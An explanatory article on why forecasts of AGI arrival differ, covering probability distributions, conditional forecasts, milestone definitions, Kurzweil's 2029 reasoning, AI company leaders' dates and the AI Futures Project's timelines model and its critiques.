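# Why AI timeline forecasts disagree, and how to weigh them

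## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People ask most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though forecasters differ on the exact threshold. Some forecasters extrapolate trends in computing power or in what AI systems can do. Others survey researchers or pool estimates from volunteers on a website.

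In late 2026, published forecasts differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI to outdo human AI researchers during 2027. In early December, the forecast on the public forecasting website Metaculus for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for a panel of AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The research group AI Impacts surveyed several thousand published AI researchers in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the survey's medians as 2047 for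 one milestone and 2116 for another.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development | 10 November 2026 |
| Metaculus crowd | First general AI system, publicly announced | April 2030 | Early December 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, by majority verdict of the panel | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
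| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, by majority verdict of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | Full automation of labor | 2116 | 2023 |

The last column matters because the expert panel answered in the spring, some months before METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues say that estimate was the biggest single influence on their November dates.

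### One forecast, several dates

Each year in the table summarizes a probability distribution, which lists the years in which the milestone might arrive and the chance of each. The chances add up to 100%, including the chance that it never arrives. To see how much a single year leaves out, suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives these chances for some milestone:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability by its end |
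|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| 2051–2099 | 10% | 100% |

The cumulative probability is the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date. The mode, or modal year, is the most likely year, here 2027. (The five years from 2031 to 2035 have a combined probability of 15%, but that is only 3% a year.) The median is the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, here 2029. The quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%, here the end of 2027 and the end of 2035. Half of the probability lies between them.

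For the mean, multiply each year by its chance and add the results, using the middle year of each longer block:

0.25 × 2027 + 0.15 × 2028 + 0.12 × 2029 + 0.08 × 2030 + 0.15 × 2033 + 0.15 × 2043 + 0.10 × 2075 ≈ 2035.7

A newspaper could accurately report that the forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year, gives even odds that the milestone arrives by 2029, or expects it in the mid-2030s on average. Of these dates, only 2027 is one by which the forecaster thinks the milestone probably won't have arrived, with a 75% chance that it comes later.

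Statisticians call this shape right-skewed. The milestone could arrive very late but not in the past, and the late years raise the mean. If the forecaster moved the last tenth of the probability from around 2075 to around 2115, the mean would rise by four years while the mode and the median stayed the same. A forecast that gives "never" any chance has no finite mean, which is a good practical reason to publish medians.

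Real forecasts look much like the invented one. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held in early 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Ord doubts that any single number can convey this spread. Most people who hear "four years" take it to mean between three and five. Ord's own median, for AI powerful enough to transform the world, is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

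Confusing the mode with the median has led to wrong news stories. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their modal year when they published, and they afterwards added a note saying that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. When the group released a new model some months afterwards, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old modal year with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. Part of the delay they reported therefore came from comparing two different statistics.

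Quartiles guard against some of this, because they show how unsure the forecaster is. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave quartiles of 2039 and 2065 around their forecast of 2050. Earlier in 2026, when the Metaculus crowd's median was November 2030, its quartiles were March 2028 and October 2036. The middle halves of these two forecasts do not overlap, so the wide uncertainty within each is not enough to reconcile them. The two forecasts may not concern the same event, however.

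The way a question is asked also affects the curve. AI Impacts distinguishes a fixed-probabilities framing (by what year will the chance be 50%?) from a fixed-years framing (what is the chance by a given year?). Respondents describe different distributions under the two framings, though a consistent respondent would describe the same one. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years with the definition held constant.

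### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast gives a date on the assumption that something else holds. The expert panel's date is an example. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave the year in which they expect this to happen, if it happens at all, and the median answer was 2050.

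Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80%, the chance that the condition holds, gives their unconditional forecast. The 50% chance by 2050 becomes roughly 40%, and the 75% chance by 2065 becomes roughly 60%. The unconditional 50% point therefore falls around the late 2050s, several years later than the date in the table. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people.

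Lifland and colleagues instead assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that someone gives a 60% chance of a milestone in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to rule 2027 out. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, and the median is no longer in 2027. The assumption matters here because Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their 2027 date applies only if that doesn't happen.

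The Metaculus question has no such condition, so its forecasters have to allow for anything that might happen in the meantime. The factors listed on its page include a collapse in funding for AI companies, strong regulation by the US government and a war over Taiwan.

### The ladder of milestones

The forecasts also date different events. Arranged roughly from narrow to broad, the main milestones form a ladder:

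- An Automated Coder is AI for which the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI for which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- AGI in the expert panel's sense is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.
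- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people.

The Metaculus milestone does not fit neatly on any rung. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, requires a single unified system that reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person through text, images and audio. The criteria also include general robotic abilities. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that these criteria are both too strict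 and too lax. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the question could stay open after AI has learned to do remote office jobs. But a system could also meet every condition without being able to do most of those jobs, because the criteria don't test long projects or new scientific insight.

Forecasters also disagree about how much time separates these milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects TED-AI to follow soon after a Superhuman AI Researcher, since a company could use the automated researcher to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually reject this step. They think progress beyond AI research depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields, that faster AI research does not supply. Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027,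 but they are less sure about TED-AI, and their estimates of its chance of arriving before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

The surveyed researchers put full automation of labor, the most demanding milestone, 69 years after HLMI. 80,000 Hours finds this gap hard to explain because occupations are made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey's definition requires only that such machines could exist.

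Any definition of AGI will leave some vagueness. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for when they will enter it, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on when they did. A precise threshold can also make a forecast depend on unimportant cases. For example, the date when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs may depend on the few that people keep for legal or personal reasons. Those jobs matter little to someone who wants to know when the world will change.

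### Whose number it is

An individual forecast is one person's considered view, based on everything that person knows and suspects. Mowshowitz, for example, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracks the medians of named people who have published at least two precise forecasts on similar definitions, so that each person's forecast can be compared with their earlier one.

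A model output comes from a set of equations. The modelers choose a range of plausible values for each input, and the computer runs the model many times, picking new values from those ranges each time. The arrival dates from all the runs form the distribution. A single run with every input at its median can give a noticeably different date from the median of all the runs.

Modelers' own forecasts can differ from their model's. The AI Futures Project reports its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts separately from the model's results. In January 2026, Lifland's personal median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. For TED-AI it was a year and a half earlier, because Lifland thought the model left out ways AI would speed up hardware research and the wider economy.

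A survey median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It need not be anyone's considered view of the whole field, and it doesn't show how far the respondents disagree. Three experts who disagree sharply, each nearly certain of a different date (2030, 2050 and 2090), produce a median of 2050. So do three experts who all answer 2050 but are unsure, and would not be surprised by a date twenty years earlier or later.

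A crowd aggregate also combines many people's forecasts, but it stays open to new and revised ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus community prediction as a "wisdom of crowds" combination of everyone who forecasts on the site. About 1,900 people have forecast on the general AI question. They chose to take part, can see the current estimate, and can revise their own whenever news arrives, so the predicted date can change from one day to the next.

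## Kurzweil's 2029 and the dates given by AI company leaders

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and he has kept to that year since. The heads of AI companies have more recently given similar or earlier dates. Newspapers usually quote only the year in both cases, although Kurzweil, at least, published the calculation behind his.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029

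The calculation compares how much computing $1,000 buys with how much computing a human brain does.

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. The explanation offered is a feedback loop. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and spending on computers grows exponentially too. Together these produce a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil fitted this one:

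calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the formula gives one calculation every 28 hours, and for 2000 about 2.5 billion a second.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The fitted curve reaches that level in late 2023.

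Kurzweil's 1999 calculation was simpler. In 1997, $2,000 of specialized chips could do about 2 billion calculations per second. Doubling that every year for 23 years brings it close to the brain's figure in 2020. Both 2020 and 2023 appear in the 2001 essay.

Kurzweil argues that the brain estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude without moving the date much. This is true as long as the curve holds. If the brain does a thousand times more computing than he assumed, the formula delays the crossing by only eight or nine years. The doubling time matters far more. At one doubling every two years, the same 23 doublings would take until 2043.

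Kurzweil acknowledged that fast hardware alone does not make a machine intelligent, so his forecast also allows time for software. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each region processes information, and reproduce those methods in a computer. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020 and that researchers would have "largely mastered" the software by 2029, about nine years later.

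Those nine years are the weakest part of the argument. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's claim, from a 2005 book, that the resolution of brain scans doubles every year and that working models of the brain follow soon after the data. But Kurzweil never converted this progress into years or compared it with the progress of hardware, so the two trends can't be used to calculate when software will catch up. Developers also built today's leading models by training them on text and other data, not by copying scanned brains. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, its software will have been developed differently from the way Kurzweil described.

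The 2005 book also dates the singularity to 2045. Kurzweil uses the term for a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected the computing power produced each year to be a billion times that of all human brains by then. AI Impacts sees no clear reason for choosing a billion, since Kurzweil expected yearly production to match the computing power of all human brains by the early 2030s, which might be disruptive enough.

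Kurzweil's stated margins of error are narrow. In 2001, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of all human brains by about 2050. In a 2008 article, he moved the date to 2055 and said it might be off "by a year or two".

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the terms of Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, set out the rules:

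- Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece by text message.
- The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
- The computer must meet both conditions before the end of 2029.

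A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member they choose together appoints the judges and the human candidates. All candidates may invent a life story.

The conversation is demanding, with 24 hours of interviews in each trial, but the test involves only text, unlike the Metaculus question about general AI. As of September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Winning would not prove his wider forecast right, because he defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and a two-hour chat doesn't test most of those tasks.

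That definition comes from a June 2024 email that Marcus (2024) published. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, had interpreted an interview to mean that Kurzweil had moved the date to about 2032. Kurzweil replied that neither the date nor the definition had changed. He said that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar than AGI and might take longer. In a January 2026 podcast quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he repeated 2029 and said he expected systems in 2026 that resemble AGI but do not convince people. In September, he still held to both 2029 and 2045, according to a Hungarian news report, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

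Kurzweil's reasoning seems to have changed more than his date. He told Science Friday in 2024 that the price curve would reach the computing power needed for human abilities in 2029. In his older version, the hardware would be ready around 2020 and the software would take the remaining years. This makes 2029 look more like a long-held judgment than the result of one calculation.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

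In March 2025 Anthropic published recommendations for the US government's AI action plan. In a blog post about them, the company wrote: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described powerful AI in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
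- It can do anything a person can do when working remotely, from using a keyboard to directing experiments.
- It carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei's summary was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to turn this into a testable forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025). Greenblatt inferred from the description that powerful AI should be able to automate AI research and development, automate the remote part of scientific research in most of the relevant fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI can plainly do none of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The first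 ability is the easiest to check, at least for people who work at AI companies.

Because July 2027 was a long way off, Greenblatt also worked out what would have to happen first, starting from the *AI 2027* scenario. Real progress was about four months behind the scenario, and Anthropic's date was about six months earlier than the scenario's, so Greenblatt compressed the remaining events into 60% of the time.

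| Date | What powerful AI by March 2027 would require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI fully, or almost fully, automates research engineering |
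| February 2027 | AI fully, or almost fully, automates AI research and development |

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and expected December 2026 to look like the table's first row. The main reason was METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The trend in those measurements implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% success, or 3-hour tasks with 80% success. METR measured this on tidy benchmark tasks, and Greenblatt guessed that the horizon for real work inside an AI company was about half as long.

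Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best ones. Engineers who work ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since progress also depends on computing power and data. And powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering is automated.

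Greenblatt had some sympathy for the reply that any trend rested on a short record, since in late 2025 AI had been doing software projects on its own for only about a year and a half. Someone who simply looked at how far AI had come in that time might reasonably expect another year and a half to be enough.

As of early December 2026, the deadline is still seven months away. If METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving at about twice its historical rate is right, progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 mostly extended past trends, and the timeline in the table was three to four times faster, so a doubling would put Anthropic between the two. Greenblatt had said in advance that such an outcome should lead skeptics to move their dates earlier and should probably lead Anthropic to move its date later.

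The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues also suggest that Anthropic's date is too early. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, but Greenblatt's version of powerful AI is more capable than that. They give TED-AI only roughly even odds by the end of that year, six months after the July deadline. Powerful AI by then is a real possibility, but even forecasters with very early dates do not consider it certain.

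### A year without a probability or a definition

Anthropic described its confidence in several ways, so it is hard to know how much it would count against the company if powerful AI does not arrive by July. The blog post says "we expect", which suggests a chance above 50%. The submission to the government says only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which might mean 25%. The same document says it "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt reads as perhaps 80% by January 2029. A miss would be a serious error for a forecaster who gave an 80% chance, but one who gave 25% should expect the event not to happen three times out of four.

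Kurzweil's "by 2029" could likewise be a median or a date by which he is almost certain his prediction will have come true. The difference would matter to someone deciding whether to start a ten-year training course.

Other leaders have offered even less to check. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He didn't give a year or say what would count as the singularity. Kurzweil uses the same word for something he expects in 2045, sixteen years after human-level AI.

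In September, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI or named a test for it. Choosing a test would not have settled the matter either, because a score can depend on how the test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning available between steps.

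Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more useful statement in late 2025. He gave March 2028 as an internal goal for automated AI research and warned that the company might be "quite wrong" about the date. The event is fairly specific, and people will be able to check whether it happens. As Redwood Research notes, it is unclear how far the date is a prediction and how far it is a target for staff.

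### What leaders know and what they gain

AI company leaders see models before the public does, and they know what their researchers plan to try next. 80,000 Hours thinks this gives them the best view of the next generation of systems. It also counts them among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, but considers them too optimistic.

AI company leaders' inside knowledge helps most with forecasts about the near future. An executive who has tested an unreleased model knows roughly what customers will be able to do in a few months, but whether AI can replace a whole research staff two years later depends on models that nobody has trained yet.

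Colleagues with similar access can also reach different conclusions. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI by early 2027, although many there expected it only somewhat later. If the unreleased models made that date obvious, more of the staff should have agreed.

However, early dates help a company raise money and attract attention, and Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers buy. Even if every leader were sincere, there would still be a selection effect, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to found or join a company trying to build it. Averaging the views of several chief executives does not remove this bias, because they all share it.

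AI company leaders have conflicting incentives. In the same podcast, Altman called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself, which suggests he isn't interested only in selling more of it. Anthropic also took a risk by naming a date close enough that people would remember it. Greenblatt gives the company credit for that, but he also wanted intermediate predictions that outsiders could have begun checking in early 2026.

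80,000 Hours concludes that progress will probably be slower than leaders expect, but perhaps by only a few years. That seems a fair adjustment for a date several years away. Leaders deserve more trust when they describe what their own company's models can already do, especially if customers will soon be able to try them.

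## The AI Futures Project's model and its moving date

Company leaders rarely show how they arrive at a date. The AI Futures Project publishes its equations and inputs, and readers can change the inputs on its website, so outsiders can see why its forecasts change. Those forecasts have moved a lot, to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier dates with each update in 2026.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the models behind the *AI 2027* scenario with its current single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model covers the path from today's AI to superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

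### How the model works

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its training compute and finds algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Each level of effective compute in the model corresponds to a level of ability.

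Since August 2026 the website has displayed this on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues assume that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI points. In August they estimated that the best AI scored 161 points and that the top score was rising by 15 points a year.

More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of programming tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. The model's curve levels off above 100%, because if it leveled off at exactly 100%, it would never get there, and people would always be better at some important tasks. The model then combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into one total. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds that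 work up.

Fast coding is of limited use to researchers who choose poor experiments, so the model also tracks "research taste", or good judgment about which experiments to run. One input sets how quickly AI's judgment improves as effective compute grows. Another sets the ratio between what a top researcher and a median one get out of the same experiments, which all three authors estimate at about four. In August, Lifland raised both inputs because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-judgment tasks that have checkable answers.

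Faster coding and better judgment speed up software research. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and judgment. This loop can accelerate progress even if the supply of computers grows no faster than before.

The loop is limited because experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and the authors expect growth in both training compute and human staff to slow. Since August the model has also included the time a company needs to train a new AI with its improved algorithms, which makes very sudden acceleration less likely.

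### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To produce a date, the model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Nobody has built one, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates a quantity it can already measure and judges what value that quantity will have when the Automated Coder arrives. Until August, the project used only METR's time horizon. It now also uses coding uplift and AI companies' revenue.

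#### Time horizon

METR had people and AI agents attempt the same tasks (170 in the original study). It timed the people who succeeded and recorded how often each AI succeeded. An AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline. The AI's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon for 80% success is about five times shorter.

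METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After a revision in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The trend does not show how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Lifland and colleagues are not sure that any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one in April, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That judgment alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months.

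Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The straight line fits fairly well outside that range, so the finding mostly casts doubt on growth rates calculated while AIs' horizons were passing through the range.

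Measurement is also getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a 20 November update on METR's tests of public models.

#### Coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate uplift. Without AI, uplift is 1, so the part that AI contributes is uplift minus 1. If that part doubles at a steady rate, the waiting time is:

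months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

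| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Wait from mid-August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

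The target in the last row is the full model's median. Using it instead of 20x shifts the forecast by only about four months, so an error in the target has a limited effect. This is an advantage over the time horizon method, where the authors are much less certain about the threshold.

The other two inputs matter more, and the evidence on them conflicts. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff gave an average answer of 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between sources like these.

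The doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of the jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but a steady exaggeration would affect the level of reported uplift more than its growth rate. Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

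The full model's date for Kokotajlo is earlier than May 2028 because the doubling time in that model shrinks as AI automates more of the work and speeds up its own development.

#### Revenue

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue rises exponentially with ECI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, about a year's progress. The AI Futures Project then guesses how much revenue a company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder.

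Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. The AI Futures Project allows for this by assuming slower growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project's median estimate for the current rate was five- to sevenfold.

#### Combining the three

Each author assigns weights to the three methods, and the model mixes the resulting distributions in those proportions. Uplift gets the most weight because the authors think its target is clearer than the other methods' targets and its growth is closer to exponential than the time horizon's.

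With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave almost the same date, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because he chose the inputs for all three and they all use the same projection of effective compute. The authors admit that they may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing them. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results first.

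They then adjust the combined result by hand. Kokotajlo hardly changed it. Lifland moved it later to allow for unknown flaws in the model, and in case progress in collecting training data doesn't keep up with progress in algorithms. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were overconfident and cut them to 60% and 80%.

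### titotal's critique of the 2025 model

Doubts about the time horizon method go back to 2025, when a computational physicist writing as titotal examined the code of the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. That model forecast when the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive. It started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with Lifland choosing ten years and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half.

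They gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and roughly 40% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. Its doubling times add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, and any threshold, however high, is reached before then. Lifland's threshold of ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year, is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Those doublings take 73 months on the exponential curve and 37 on the superexponential one, so the choice of curve alone can halve the wait.

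The starting point had surprisingly little effect. When a Reddit user cut it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

The 10% figure, by contrast, was one of the inputs that most affected the result. But the original code used exactly 10% in every superexponential run and also held the starting horizon fixed, so the published range of dates was narrower than it should have been.

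titotal also thought the authors had done very little to test the model against past data. They had used an estimate of the current doubling time instead of fitting a curve to the whole record, so a temporary burst of progress could distort the entire forecast. Growth had recently sped up, but that is weak evidence for this particular curve. It could equally mean a lasting shift to a faster exponential, or a one-time gain from training AI to work as an agent.

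One of the authors' arguments supported the opposite conclusion. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. As titotal explained, this makes progress look faster than it is when measured by release dates, because the older models were released longer after they were finished.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and treated the 10% figure as uncertain in a revised model. The two still disagreed about method, and titotal thought most of the objections also applied to the revised model.

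The AI Futures Project's best argument for a curve that reaches infinity is that a superhuman AI should be able to handle tasks of any length. If so, the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. But a forecaster can't infer from this when the curve will bend or how sharply, and the date depends on both.

By August 2026 the authors themselves had listed the uncertain threshold and the dispute over superexponential growth as "huge weaknesses" of the time horizon method. The simple uplift calculation avoids the second problem, since growth with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity at a finite date, but its inputs are still largely a matter of judgment.

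### How the date has moved

The group has changed its headline milestone twice, so only some of its dates are directly comparable.

| Date of the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (mode 2027) | 2031 |
| Late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | – |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
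| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median first slipped, from 2027 to 2028, while the group was still working on *AI 2027*. They left the scenario set in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

In December 2025 the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, in large part because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding completely. Lifland's own view moved less than the model did. The old model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's median was already 2030.

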